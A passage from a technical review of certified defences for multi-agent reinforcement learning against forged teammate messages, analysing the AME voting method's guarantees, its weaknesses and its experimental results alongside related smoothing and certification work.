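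[ Σ binom(B,j) · binom(G,D−j) ] / binom(T,D), summed over j from 0 to v − 1.

This is the probability that a random draw contains fewer than v contaminated subsets. If the draw does, at least one of the winner's v votes came from a clean subset, so the action is benign.

The difficulty is that v is known only after the draw, and both the draw and the attacker influence it. Suppose the agent in FoodCollector samples five pairs and all five vote for south-west. The formula gives a probability of at least 98.7% that this action is benign, because only 1,287 of the 98,280 possible draws consist entirely of contaminated pairs. But suppose the attacker makes all 13 contaminated pairs vote for south-west, while the 15 clean pairs spread their votes over the other eight moves, with at most two pairs per move. A unanimous vote of five can then come only from five contaminated pairs, so whenever the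 agent sees one, the action is certain not to be benign.

The calculation is still useful if the agent fixes its standard in advance, for example by certifying an action only when all five votes agree. A false certificate then requires five contaminated pairs, so at most 1.3% of draws can produce one, whatever the attacker does. This figure limits how often the procedure fails, but it doesn't give the probability that a particular certified action is benign.

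At 1.3% per step, an episode of 200 steps could contain two or three false certificates on average. Keeping the risk for the whole episode at 5% requires a limit of 0.025% per step. With 15 sampled pairs, that means requiring 12 matching votes, since the chance of drawing 12 or more contaminated pairs is about 0.016%. A full vote needs only 14 out of 28, so sampling would halve the number of runs but raise the required agreement from 50% to 80%. That is a poor trade for a network as small as FoodCollector's.

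### Disjoint groups of senders

Random samples need secrecy and large numbers because the agent does not control how the subsets overlap. The agent can instead divide the senders into 2C + 1 disjoint groups and run the base policy once on each. Each forged message contaminates only its own group, so C forgeries leave at least C + 1 groups clean. The clean groups are therefore a majority, and the median of all the groups' proposals stays within the range of the clean ones.

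For 29 messages and three forgeries, this gives seven groups of four with one message left over. The agent runs the base policy seven times, compared with 118,755 times for all the subsets of five. The policy needs no new training, because AME trains it on random subsets, and a group of four could have been one of them. The certificate holds with certainty, even if the attacker knows the groups.

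Cao and colleagues compared both approaches for federated learning. They wanted each hostile device to influence few groups, and with disjoint groups it can influence only one. They assign each device to a group by a fixed calculation on its user ID, because a device cannot change its ID after registering. Agents need the same precaution. If an agent grouped its teammates by the positions they report, one forged position could move several senders into different groups, which would invalidate the count of clean groups. The grouping may change from step to step, as long as the messages do not influence it.

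Evidence from images suggests that disjoint groups can protect as well as random subsets. In *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, Hammoudeh and Lowd divide the pixels of an image into disjoint sets and train a separate model on each. They report that the defence ran up to 3,000 times faster than the leading alternatives based on random ablation and similar methods, and that the median certificate rose from 10 to 13 pixels on CIFAR-10 and from 10 to 12 on MNIST. The result may not carry over fully to AME, because each of their models specialises in one set of pixels, while AME's single network has to handle every combination of senders.

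With disjoint groups, the agent loses some information per decision because each group holds at most n/(2C+1) messages, about two-thirds of the limit when voting over all subsets for C between 1 and 3. Disjoint groups also produce few votes. With seven groups and three forgeries, an action needs four votes to pass the vote check, so an attacker can block it unless all four clean groups agree. Smaller groups relax this requirement. Fourteen pairs leave 11 clean groups, and agreement among any four of them is enough.

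Disjoint groups offer little in a small team. With two forgeries, FoodCollector would need five groups, and its eight messages can fill five equal groups only if each group holds one message. Four groups of two would leave two clean and two contaminated, which is a tie.

The result also depends on who shares a group. If the only two teammates who have seen blue food are in the same group, their reports decide one vote, whereas in different groups they could decide two. Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues (2026) found in *CARVY-FL* that this sensitivity is a serious problem in federated learning when devices hold very different data. They put devices with different kinds of data in the same group, so that each group had a broad mixture, and this tolerated nearly twice as many hostile devices as random grouping. A team of drones could similarly group drones that patrol different areas, provided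 a schedule fixes the areas in advance.

### Overlapping windows

With a few dozen runs, a designer can do better than disjoint groups. The designer arranges the 29 senders in a fixed ring and uses windows of k neighbours as the subsets, one starting at each sender. This gives 29 windows, and each message appears in exactly k of them. C forgeries contaminate at most C × k windows, so clean windows are in the majority whenever C × k is less than half the number of windows. The column method for patches in images uses the same wrap-around arrangement.

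| Forged (C) | All subsets | Disjoint groups | Windows on a ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | k = 14, 77,558,760 runs | k = 9, 3 runs | k = 14, 29 runs |
| 2 | k = 8, 4,292,145 runs | k = 5, 5 runs | k = 7, 29 runs |
| 3 | k = 5, 118,755 runs | k = 4, 7 runs | k = 4, 29 runs |

Against one forgery, the windows allow the same subset size as the full vote and need 29 runs instead of 77 million. Against two, their subsets are one message smaller than the full vote's. Against three, their subsets are no larger than the disjoint groups, but the windows use every message and make the vote check harder to block, because 13 of the at least 17 clean windows are enough to pass it.

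These figures come from counting alone, and nobody seems to have tested either arrangement on messages between agents. The full vote may perform better because it averages over every combination of teammates, while a fixed ring or grouping always combines the same ones. A designer could reduce this disadvantage by reordering the ring at every step on a published schedule, since the count holds for any order.

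The closest published designs are used for a different purpose, verifying neural networks. A covering design, as *FocusBranch* (2026) defines it, is a collection of blocks of k elements chosen so that every set of t elements lies inside at least one block. To prove that no change to t pixels can alter a label, verification programs let all the pixels in a block vary at once and prove that the label stays the same. If the proof succeeds for every block, it covers every choice of t pixels. Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs*, note that the number of blocks is still very high, and speed up the search by predicting the block sizes of candidate designs without constructing them.

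A covering design could specify which messages to hide. The agent in FoodCollector can arrange its eight messages in four pairs and hide two pairs at a time, which takes six runs of four messages each. Any two forged messages lie inside at least one hidden set, so at least one run uses only honest messages. But if the two forgeries belong to different pairs, the other five runs each include a forged message, and a vote would follow them. Voting needs a majority of clean subsets, and a covering design guarantees only one. A covering design would suit a method that hides messages and looks for agreement, like the masking defences for images, better than it suits AME.

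### Removing suspects before the vote

The limit on k depends on both n and C, so an agent that could identify a forged message and discard it would be able to use larger subsets. Sun and colleagues propose to do this with their detector, which tests the messages one at a time. If a_j is the action that message j alone leads to, the action bias of that message is

β_j = the sum, over all coordinates, of the distance between a_j and the median of the single-message actions.

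The agent discards the messages with the largest bias and votes on the rest. In Sun and colleagues' example, a team of 30 faces three forged messages, so the subset size k can be at most 5. If the agent discards one forged message, 28 messages remain, two of them forged, and k can rise to 8. At k = 8 the condition only just holds, with 50.3% of the subsets clean, and the number of subsets rises from 118,755 to 3,108,105.

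That calculation assumes that the discarded message was forged. If the agent discards an honest message instead, all three forgeries remain among the 28, and at k = 8 only 35% of the subsets are clean. The attacker then controls the vote, and the certificate no longer holds. Sun and colleagues say that the detector is not guaranteed to be accurate, so at k = 8 the certificate is only as reliable as the detector.

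The twenty-episode test was also easier than this task, because the same two senders stayed hacked throughout. The test could average each sender's action bias over all the episodes, which is 4,000 steps in FoodCollector. To raise k at a particular step, the agent has to judge each message at that step, and the threat model allows the attacker to forge different messages from one step to the next.

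An attacker who knows about the detector can also exploit it by writing its three forgeries so that each one alone leads to an action near the median. An honest message, such as a lone true report, then has the largest bias. The agent discards that message, raises k to 8 and becomes easier to mislead than it would be without the detector.

A safer rule is to discard suspect messages without raising k. With 29 messages, three of them forged, an agent that keeps k = 5 can discard up to three messages and still have a majority of clean subsets. Even if all three discarded messages were honest, 51% of the subsets drawn from the remaining 26 would be clean. Correct detections reduce the number of forgeries in the vote, and the agent keeps its certificate despite the information it loses to mistaken ones.

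### Changing k when the votes are split

Sun and colleagues suggest lowering k at run time for more robustness and raising it when the winning action has too few votes. These suggestions conflict. An action has too few votes exactly when it fails the vote check, so both suggestions apply in the same situation.

Larger subsets may help when subsets without forged messages disagree because they contain too little information, but not when forged messages have split the vote. The agent sees only the vote counts, which may be the same in both cases.

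The share of votes needed to pass the check also rises with k. With 29 messages and three forgeries, the winner needs 14% of the votes at k = 1, 29% at k = 3, 45% at k = 5 and 64% at k = 8. Raising k from 3 to 5 helps only if the winner's share grows by more than 16 percentage points. Above k = 5 the attacker can always block the check, because fewer than half of the subsets are clean.

If an agent raised k whenever the votes were split, the attacker could also decide when k rises. The attacker could forge messages that split the vote at k = 5, then control 64% of the subsets once the agent switched to k = 8. Trying smaller subsets doesn't carry this risk, because lowering k reduces the share of subsets the attacker can contaminate.

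The best k also depends on the type of action. For continuous actions, the certificate never fails once the clean-majority condition holds, and Sun and colleagues found that larger subsets earned more reward when nobody attacked, so the largest permitted k is a sensible default. For discrete actions, an attacker can easily block the vote check at that k. At k = 5, an attacker with three forgeries can make the check fail unless 81% of the clean subsets agree. At k = 3, 41% need to agree. A designer who wants a certificate at most steps should therefore start well below the limit and raise k only if the base policy performs poorly in the simulator.

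## From safe single actions to a bound on reward

An agent that takes only benign actions can still lose reward, because an attacker can choose a poor benign action at every step and the losses add up over an episode. Sun and colleagues therefore prove two more certificates, for total reward. With discrete actions, an attacked agent earns at least as much as the base policy earns in its worst run without an attack. With continuous actions, it earns at least the base policy's average reward minus a penalty that depends on the task.

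### Matching an attacked run with an honest one

A run is the record of one episode, with its observations, messages, actions and rewards. Suppose the vote check passes at every step. The certificate for discrete actions is then

lowest total reward of the ensemble policy under attack ≥ lowest total reward of the base policy without an attack.

On the right-hand side, the base policy acts as it does in training and draws one random subset of honest messages at each step. The proof finds an honest run to match every attacked one. In FoodCollector it goes like this:

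1. Under attack, the ensemble policy takes some action at the first step, say north. Because the check passes, at least one clean pair of messages leads the base policy north.
2. Without an attack, the base policy might draw exactly that pair, since all 28 are equally likely. It would then go north too.
3. The world reacts to the agent's moves and not to the messages it received, so the same reward and the same next observation can follow in both runs.
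4. The same argument applies at every later step, so the two runs can end with the same total.

An attacked agent can therefore get only total rewards that the base policy could get by drawing the wrong pairs, so its total is at least the lowest of these. Sun and colleagues also require the clean-majority condition, but the proof doesn't use it.

### How bad the worst honest run can be

The certified total is the lowest across every starting layout of food and poison and every sequence of pairs the agent might draw. With 28 pairs and 200 steps, there are about 10^289 sequences. If even one sequence in one layout keeps the blue agent away from its food for the whole episode, the certified total is at most −100 points, ignoring discounting.

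Suppose that one of the 28 honest pairs leads away from the food at every step. By chance, the base policy would make ten bad moves in a row only about once in 300 trillion tries. But an attacker can steer the vote to that pair's move, as it steered the blue agent north in the earlier example. If the attacker does this at every step, every action is still certified, but the agent never reaches its food. The reward certificate is still correct, because the base policy could have drawn that pair 200 times in a row.

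Sun and colleagues suggest that a designer can estimate the lowest total reward by running the base policy during training. But the lowest total in a sample is never below the true minimum, so any error is on the unsafe side. Training in FoodCollector lasts two million steps, or 10,000 episodes. If one episode in a million is disastrous, the chance of seeing one during training is about 1%. If none of 10,000 runs of the finished policy falls below −40 points, a designer can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.03% of runs do. But that gives little assurance when the attacker, rather than chance, decides which benign action wins.

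The designer has to search for the true minimum. *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) does this for a single agent whose observations an attacker can alter slightly. In each state, it works out every action the attacker could cause, follows each one in a separate branch of a tree, and takes the lowest total reward among the completed branches. It prunes the tree and reuses earlier results to keep the search manageable, but the method works only for deterministic games.

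A designer could do the same for AME in a simulator by running the base policy on all 28 honest pairs in each state and branching on each benign action. Even two actions per step would give up to about 10^60 branches over 200 steps, so this is practical only for short episodes or for games where many branches reach the same states. It would not work in InventoryManager, where the buyers choose distributors at random.

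The search can also skip the vote check. For each of the 28 ways to pick two forged messages, the designer counts the votes of the 15 clean pairs. The attacker can make an action win only if its clean votes, plus the 13 votes from the other pairs, are at least the clean votes of every rival. Branching on those actions covers the steps where the check fails and leaves out benign actions that no attacker could force.

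### One failed check

The certificate for discrete actions requires the check to pass at every step. If the check passed with 99% probability at each step, independently, it would pass at all 200 steps in only 13% of episodes. An attacker can void the certificate at any single step where the honest messages disagree enough for it to block the check.

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, object to all reward guarantees of this kind. They point out that when the guarantee for one action fails, the guarantee for the total reward becomes vacuous or impractical to compute. In their example, the table tennis video game Pong, an agent's moves matter far more when the ball is approaching its paddle than when it is flying away, but a requirement on every step treats these moves alike.

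The agent could repair part of this by acting on its own observations whenever the check fails, because the matching honest run can do the same. The minimum must then also cover honest runs in which the agent ignores its messages at any number of steps. This lowers the minimum further, but the attacker can no longer void the certificate by blocking one vote.

### The loss with continuous actions

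The matching argument fails for continuous actions, because the median can be an action that no pair proposed. An attacked agent may then reach situations that the base policy never meets. Sun and colleagues instead limit the loss in value, which is the total discounted reward an agent can expect from a given state onwards. For every state s and every attack within the limit,

V_attacked(s) ≥ V_base(s) − (ε_R + γ V_max ε_P) / (1 − γ).

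V_base is the value of the base policy with random honest subsets and no attack, so the comparison is with an average and not with the worst run. The other terms are:

- **ε_R**, the largest difference in immediate reward between any two actions in the box that the benign actions span, over all states.
- **ε_P**, the largest difference in what happens next. For two actions in the box, it adds up the absolute differences between the probabilities of each possible next state. It is 0 if the two actions have the same consequences and 2 if they never lead to the same state.
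- **V_max**, the largest absolute value that any policy can have in any state.
- **γ**, the discount factor.

For the proof, let G be the largest gap between V_base and V_attacked in any state. Both policies choose actions inside the same box, so three things can separate them over one step. Their immediate rewards differ by at most ε_R. The next states may be more or less likely, which changes the expected future reward by at most γ V_max ε_P. And if both policies reach the same next state, their values there differ by at most G, which the discount reduces to γG. Hence

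G ≤ ε_R + γ V_max ε_P + γG,

and solving for G gives the bound.

In a task with rewards between 0 and 1 at each step and γ = 0.99, V_max is 100. If ε_R is 0.1 and ε_P is 0.01, any two actions in the box have nearly the same consequences, yet the permitted loss is (0.1 + 0.99) / 0.01 = 109. Every policy in this task has a value between 0 and 100, so the bound guarantees nothing.

A sharper proof would lower the permitted loss to about 60, because when all values lie between 0 and 100, a shift in the next-state probabilities can change the expected value by at most 50ε_P rather than 100ε_P. Getting the permitted loss below 10 with the original formula would require ε_R of about 0.05 and ε_P of about 0.0005.

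Such small values of ε_R and ε_P are hard to reach because both are maxima over all states. In FoodCollector, an agent loses a point when it touches poison. If the box in even one state contains both an action that touches poison and an action that avoids it, ε_R is at least 1, and this alone permits a loss of 100. ε_P is worse, because if an agent's acceleration fully determines its next velocity, accelerations of 0.005 and 0.006 never lead to the same state. ε_P then takes its maximum value of 2 although the two actions are almost identical, and the permitted loss is at least 198 times V_max. A bound that measured how far apart the next states are, instead of whether they coincide, would fit moving agents better.

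Sun and colleagues suggest measuring ε_R and ε_P during training, and training the policy to make them small. As with the lowest total, a measurement covers only the states the agent visited, so it can miss the one state that determines the maximum. The formula is more useful for showing what the loss depends on. If all clean pairs propose the same action in every state, the box shrinks to a point, both terms are zero and the attack does not reduce the reward. As with the median's action certificate, no attacker can void this guarantee in the middle of an episode.

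### Forged messages that stay in memory

Both reward certificates depend on a history free of forged content. Sun and colleagues update the history from the agent's own observations, which the attacker cannot alter. But an agent often needs to remember what its teammates told it earlier, and then its history includes forged messages too.

In FoodCollector, forgeries from different steps can accumulate in the list of latest messages and quickly break the certificates. If an attacker limited to two forgeries per step keeps switching senders, and can send messages in a teammate's name at any time, it fills all eight places in four steps, leaving none of the 28 pairs free of forgeries. Honest teammates replace a forgery only when they next see blue food. The certificates still hold if the attacker controls the same two senders throughout the episode, because the list then never contains more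 than two forgeries.

Agents could delete old messages. If an agent keeps messages for L steps and the attacker forges C per step, up to C × L of the stored messages may be false. With one forgery per step, an agent in FoodCollector can keep messages for two steps and still vote over pairs, or for three steps and vote over single messages. With two forgeries per step, it cannot keep messages for even two steps, because half of the list may then be false.

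The problem is harder when the network has its own memory. In another of Sun and colleagues' test tasks, nine agents classify a handwritten digit together. At each of five steps, every agent sees a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, moves and exchanges messages. The agents use a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which carries an internal state of 128 numbers from one step to the next. Messages feed into that state, so one forged message at the first step can alter it. Because the voting rule uses the same history for every subset, all 28 pairs are then contaminated from the second step on, even if the attacker never forges another message.

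A designer can avoid this by updating the memory only with the agent's own observations and processing messages in a part of the network that has no memory. The designer could also keep a separate memory for each of the 28 pairs. Two permanently hacked senders would spoil 13 memories and leave 15 clean, the same split as with ordinary votes, but an attacker that switches senders would gradually spoil them all.

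Kumar and colleagues also had to account for memory, because their agents choose actions from several recent frames of a game. In their threat model, the attacker alters each frame once, when it first appears, and the alteration remains for as long as the agent remembers the frame. They limit the attack over the whole episode, so a frame that the agent uses five times counts only once. AME limits the attack at each step, so a forged message counts against the limit again at every step it stays in memory.

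### Honest teammates who pass on false information

Sun and colleagues state both reward certificates for a single agent whose teammates follow fixed policies. This assumption is harmless if teammates report only what they see themselves, as in FoodCollector and InventoryManager, and if nobody attacks them. It is doubtful in the digit task, where the network that writes an agent's messages also reads the messages the agent has received. A victim misled at the first step may send a distorted message to its eight teammates, and their next messages back may be distorted as a result. Although nobody has hacked these teammates, their messages count as forged in the proof because they differ from what they would have sent without the attack. The victim may then receive eight forged messages instead of two.

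Restricting messages to first-hand observations removes this route, but an attacker can also influence what teammates observe. In FoodCollector, the red agent cannot push or block the blue agent, but where red goes determines which food it sees. If an attacker misleads red into searching an empty corner, red honestly has nothing to report, and blue may receive less informative messages than it ever did in training.

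The matching argument extends to this case when all nine agents use AME and pass the vote check at every step. Each agent's move is then one that its base policy could have made, so the whole team's run could have happened without an attack. The minimum reward is lower, though, because it now includes runs in which all nine agents draw bad pairs at the same time. If one teammate runs an undefended policy or fails a check, the team may enter a run that could never happen in training, and the victim's certificate no longer applies.

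### Guarantees from added noise

Most other reward certificates in reinforcement learning protect one agent's observations against small changes. Policy smoothing, the method of Kumar and colleagues, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every observation. The attacker has a budget B for the whole episode, which limits the square root of the sum of the squares of all its changes. It may watch the game and save its budget for critical moments. If the noisy agent reaches a given total reward with probability p when nobody attacks, then under attack it still reaches that total with probability at least

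Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With B equal to σ, a probability of 99% falls to at worst 91%, and one of 90% to at worst 61%. Applying this to many reward thresholds gives a lower bound on the average total.

This guarantee allows individual actions to change, so one vulnerable step doesn't void it. Kumar and colleagues estimated the bounds from 10,000 episodes at 95% confidence. In a one-point version of Pong and in Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the guaranteed average was higher than what undefended agents achieved under attack. This is a stronger practical result than AME's, because neither of AME's reward certificates comes with a computed value. But the guarantee weakened as games grew longer, and the bounds for full games of Pong were much less useful than those for single points.

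Noise is also a poor defence against forgery. An attacker who flips all 16 numbers in two FoodCollector messages from −1 to 1 uses a budget of 8 in one step and about 113 over an episode. Noise with a standard deviation of 113 would drown out messages whose numbers lie between −1 and 1.

Wu and colleagues instead limit the attacker to a change of size ε at each step. Besides the tree search, they certify the average total reward and its percentiles, and both guarantees weaken with the square root of the number of steps. Over 200 steps with ε at a tenth of σ, their bound on the average permits a loss larger than the range of possible totals. Their percentile bound still guarantees that the median total under attack is at least roughly the 8th percentile of the noisy agent's totals without an attack. The tree search gave the tightest results in Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, where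 for some agents the guaranteed total equalled the total under an actual attack over a wide range of attack sizes. In Pong it guaranteed a total above zero only for small attacks.

Mu, Soriano Marcolino and colleagues (2023), in *ReCePS*, compute the lower bound on the average directly by solving a convex optimisation problem, without splitting the reward into thresholds. Their bounds were tighter than those of policy smoothing for larger attack budgets, especially in Freeway, though the advantage shrank as the noise grew. They also certify against an attacker who can replace the agent's chosen action a limited number of times. The agent defends itself by taking an action other than its best one with a fixed probability. Like AME's certificate, this one depends on the number of changes and not their size, but the changes are to actions over an episode rather than to messages at a single step.

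### Guarantees for teams and for training data

Mu, Ruan and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extend smoothing to teams. They allow small changes to each agent's observations and compute how large a change leaves that agent's action the same. In a given state, the team's guarantee is that of its least robust agent. They tested QMIX and a similar training algorithm, VDN, with two and four agents. Adding agents is likely to weaken the team's guarantee, but it makes AME's certificates easier to obtain if C stays the same.

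CroMAC, from *Robust Multi-agent Communication via Multi-view Message Certification*, is the method closest to AME in subject because it protects messages between agents. It treats each message as a view of the same underlying state and uses a neural network to combine the views into a single internal representation. It then computes a lower bound on each action's value that holds if the representation shifts by no more than a certain limit, and the agent picks the action with the highest lower bound. This allows all the messages to change a little, so it covers attacks that AME excludes. However, a completely rewritten message may shift the representation beyond the limit. The bound also applies only to a network's estimates of future reward. Kumar and colleagues criticise an earlier single-agent certificate for this, because stable estimates do not guarantee the reward an agent actually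 receives.

*COPA* (2022) addresses attacks made before deployment. In offline reinforcement learning, a policy learns from a fixed set of recorded episodes, some of which an attacker may have corrupted. COPA trains several policies on separate parts of the data and combines their choices in one of three ways. For a given number of corrupted recordings, it certifies that the action in a state stays the same and gives a lower bound on total reward. It counts much as AME does, with recordings in place of messages. AME's certificates assume clean training, so a team would need both defences if an attacker could reach both its training data and its messages.

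Small disturbances compound over an episode, so training against an attacker of fixed strength is either too destructive or too cautious. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead adjusts the attacker's strength in each state so that the agent can still achieve a chosen fraction of the gap between normal and worst-case reward. This is a training method and gives no certificate.

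*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) certifies a bound on the expected utility of the total reward when an attacker can alter observations within a limit. A utility function can give bad outcomes more weight than good ones, so the bound lies between an average and a minimum. Agents trained to avoid risk generally had higher guaranteed totals than agents trained on the plain average, particularly against large attacks, but too much caution lowered the totals.

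AME trains its base policy to maximise average reward, which a single misleading pair of messages barely affects. Penalising rare bad outcomes during training might leave fewer such pairs, and so fewer of the votes an attacker needs to steer the agent towards its worst run.

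## What the experiments measured

Neither of AME's reward certificates comes with a computed value, so the evidence on how much reward an attacked agent keeps comes from experiments.

### Tasks and attackers

Sun and colleagues tested AME in both versions of FoodCollector, in InventoryManager and in the nine-agent digit task. They used subsets of two messages (k = 2) in every test because, in teams of nine or ten, this is the largest size at which most subsets contain no forged message when two messages are forged. They compared AME with an undefended policy that reads every message and a policy trained against two learned attackers. Each score is an average over five training runs with different random seeds.

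Sun and colleagues plot the scores but don't tabulate them. In the workshop version, the scales run from 0 to −100 for FoodCollector, from −5 to −10 for InventoryManager, and from 0.7 to 1 for precision in the digit task. A FoodCollector agent that avoids poison and finishes its food at step 80 scores −40.

Two kinds of attacker forged the messages. One followed a fixed rule, and the other was a neural network that learned what to send.

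| Task | Fixed rule | Learned attacker |
|---|---|---|
| FoodCollector | sets each number at random to 1 or −1 | outputs eight numbers between −1 and 1 |
| InventoryManager | shuffles, swaps or mirrors the true demand figures | chooses each product's share but keeps the true total |
| Digit task | sends a random message | outputs numbers between −3 and 3 |

Suppose a hacked distributor's customers asked for 20, 7 and 3 units of the three products. The swapping rule exchanges the highest and lowest figures and reports 3, 7 and 20. The mirroring rule reflects each figure around the average of 10 and reports 0, 13 and 17. Both reports still add up to 30. The threat model allows an attacker to report a million units, but none did in this task, so the tests probably understate how badly an undefended distributor could do.

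The learned attacker trains with the same algorithm as the agents, and its reward is the negative of the victim's reward. In the two games, all the forgeries go to one chosen victim, and the scores are that agent's own rewards. In the digit task, the attacker alters C of the messages that each of the nine agents receives, so every agent is a victim.

### Results with up to three forgeries

Under the learned attacker, the rewards of the undefended agents and the adversarially trained agents fell drastically in both games. AME's reward with one or two forgeries stayed close to its reward with none, as Sun and colleagues expected from the theory. With three forgeries, AME still did better than the other two policies, even though only 10 of FoodCollector's 28 message pairs were free of forgeries.

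With three forgeries, the attacker had a message in 18 of the 28 pairs, enough to win any vote if it could sway all of them. But 15 of those pairs also held an honest message, which the base policy may often have followed instead. The learned attacker evidently didn't find forgeries that reliably overcame the honest messages.

AME also worked with QMIX, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action, so AME's benefit doesn't depend on the way PPO trains a policy. In the discrete version of FoodCollector, QMIX with AME was much more robust than QMIX alone, and its reward stayed stable as the number of forgeries grew.

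In the digit task, the learned attacker misled both the undefended team and the adversarially trained one, while AME considerably improved precision and recall. Random messages did much less harm, and the undefended team coped moderately well with a few of them. This may be because each agent's network averages the messages it receives. One forged message out of eight can move a number in that average by at most 0.75, on a scale from −3 to 3.

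When six of the eight messages were random, the undefended team's performance fell a lot and AME's stayed high. Only one of the 28 pairs of messages is clean in that case, so clean pairs can't have outvoted the others. The random messages presumably pushed the contaminated pairs in different directions, and 12 of those pairs still held an honest message. The team also averages the nine agents' predictions at the end of the episode, which further reduces the effect of individual errors. A learned attacker that pushed every pair the same way could have done far more damage.

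The result on the digit task is purely empirical. It provides no evidence about the certificates, because the agents carry a memory that forged messages can enter.

Sun and colleagues presented a version of the paper as a poster at ICLR in 2023. In its abstract, they repeat the earlier text's claim that the experiments showed a significant improvement in robustness in several environments, but they give no scores.

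### How much the vote itself contributes

With two forged messages, Sun and colleagues also reduced D, the number of pairs the agent evaluates, from all 28 to one. The reward under attack fell as D fell, but even at D = 1, AME agents in FoodCollector earned much more than undefended agents.

An agent with D = 1 does not vote. It draws one random pair of messages at each step and does what the base policy recommends. Some of AME's robustness must therefore come from reading few messages and randomly changing which ones it reads. When two messages are forged, an undefended agent reads both for every decision, while an agent that reads one random pair sees at least one of them in only 46% of its decisions.

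Movement probably helps as well. If a forged report sends the agent south-west on some steps and honest reports send it north-east on the others, it still makes progress towards its food. In FoodCollector, the base policy remembers no earlier messages beyond the stored list, so a bad pair at one step does not affect how the agent reads a good pair at the next. A 200-step episode works a little like a vote spread over time. This would not protect an agent for which one wrong move is fatal, such as a drone beside a building, whereas a vote over all the pairs protects each move separately.

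As the theory predicts, increasing the subset size k raised the reward when nobody attacked, but also raised the risk that a decision included a forged message. With two forged messages, k = 2 balanced these effects well. Policies with k above 2 were still more robust than the undefended and adversarially trained policies, even though most of their subsets contained a forged message. The pattern was similar in the continuous version of FoodCollector and in InventoryManager.

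### When messages do more harm than silence

Under strong learned attacks, the undefended and adversarially trained agents sometimes earned less than the agents that Sun and colleagues had trained without messages.

An agent trained with honest messages learns to go where its teammates send it, because in training that is nearly always right, so it has little reason to learn what to do when the reported food isn't there. In FoodCollector the agent's observation includes its position, its velocity and what its sensors detect, but no record of where it has already looked. If a forger keeps reporting blue food in an empty corner, the blue agent may go there and stay, losing half a point at every step. An agent trained without messages has had to learn to search, so it keeps exploring and has some chance of finding the food.

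The explanation is a conjecture, because Sun and colleagues report the result without following individual episodes.

### Why adversarial training failed

Adversarial training restored almost all the lost accuracy in Tu and colleagues' vehicle experiments, where the attacker could change every number only slightly. In Sun and colleagues' experiments it was no more robust than no defence at all, even though they alternated between training the attacker and the victim for ten iterations.

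They suggest three causes: the team is large, the victim doesn't know which messages are forged, and the forgeries differ greatly from the originals. In FoodCollector there are 28 ways to choose which two of the eight messages are forged. Because the victim's network receives the messages in shuffled order, it can't learn to discount a particular position in the list. It can only learn what the current attacker's forgeries look like, and the attacker then trains again and sends different ones.

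A policy could escape this cycle by ignoring messages, but it would then lose the benefit of honest ones. AME has a built-in rule, "follow the larger group", which a network trained against one attacker at a time would learn only by chance.

*Communication-robust multi-agent learning by adaptable auxiliary multi-agent adversary generation* also warns that naive adversarial training may make a team generalise less well. It instead alternates between training the team against a population of attackers and changing that population with an evolutionary method. Those attackers may alter every channel in a different way, which is more than AME's threat model allows. Xue and colleagues similarly trained their message filter against a growing population of attackers. Both methods prepare the team only for the attackers it has met and others like them.

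### The price when nobody attacks

An agent that votes over pairs of messages loses information even when every message is honest. A simple calculation for InventoryManager gives an idea of the size of this effect. It assumes a market in which an average distributor's customers want 20, 7 and 3 units, and a distributor that orders the average of the reports it uses, including its own figures from the previous step. The table estimates the root-mean-square difference between the distributor's stock and the next step's demand. These estimates are not experimental results.

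| Information used | Typical miss per step |
|---|---|
| the true demand pattern | 5.3 |
| its own figures only | 7.5 |
| all ten reports, honest | 5.6 |
| all ten reports, two of them mirrored | 7.5 |
| median over 36 pairs, all honest | about 5.8 |
| median over 36 pairs, two reports mirrored | a little over 6 |

Even a distributor that knows the true pattern misses by about 5 units, because its customers arrive at random. The workshop version's scale of −5 to −10 therefore makes sense as an average per step.

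On these figures, messages add about two units per step, and voting loses only about a tenth of that gain. Two mirrored reports cancel the whole benefit for a distributor that averages all reports, since it orders about 16 units of the first product instead of 20. A distributor that takes the median orders about 18. AME fits this task well because every honest report describes the same market, and it would lose more where honest reports differ.

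Yu and colleagues found a much larger loss of performance in their three games. They measured how many steps a team needed to finish, and AME's teams were slow even with no attack, which worsened AME's overall results. They attribute the slowness to the vote, which stops an agent from using information that only one teammate has.

In their version of FoodCollector, when any teammate can report an agent's target, usually only one can. Five agents search a 1 by 1 field, and each can see targets within a distance of 0.2, about an eighth of the area. If an agent's four teammates stand at random places, exactly one of them sees its target about 34% of the time, and two or more see it only 8% of the time. In Sun and colleagues' version, each agent keeps the latest message from each of its eight teammates, so reports from different moments can support each other.

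Their Predator Prey game is similar. Five agents look for one stationary prey on a 10 by 10 grid, and each sees only one square around itself. The first agent to reach the prey can tell the others where it is, but no other agent can confirm the report at that moment. In Treasure Hunt, only the treasure's owner ever knows where the treasure is.

These games were a hard but fair test for AME. Teams often communicate because one member knows something the others don't.

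### Tests by a rival team

Yu and colleagues ran the only comparison here in which somebody else trained AME. They compared it with ADMAC, with adversarial training and with TARMAC, an undefended method in which agents learn how much attention to give each message. For each setting they trained five models and ran 500 test episodes. They used four attacks:

- Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, added to numbers that range from −1 to 1.
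- Ten random messages, from which the attacker picks the most damaging.
- A single step of size 1 for each number, in the direction that hurts most.
- Five smaller steps of 0.3 in the same manner.

The last three attacks alter messages to make the agents' best actions less likely. The same altered message goes to four teammates and has to mislead all of them at once, which is harder than misleading the single victim in Sun and colleagues' games, who receives forgeries made for it alone.

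The attacker altered each message independently with probability p. In a team of five, clean subsets are a majority if at most one message is forged when k = 1, and only if none is forged when k = 2. The table gives the share of steps, calculated from p, at which an agent receives no more forgeries than this.

| Probability p | At most one message altered (limit for k = 1) | No message altered (limit for k = 2) |
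|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 66% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 41% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 6% |

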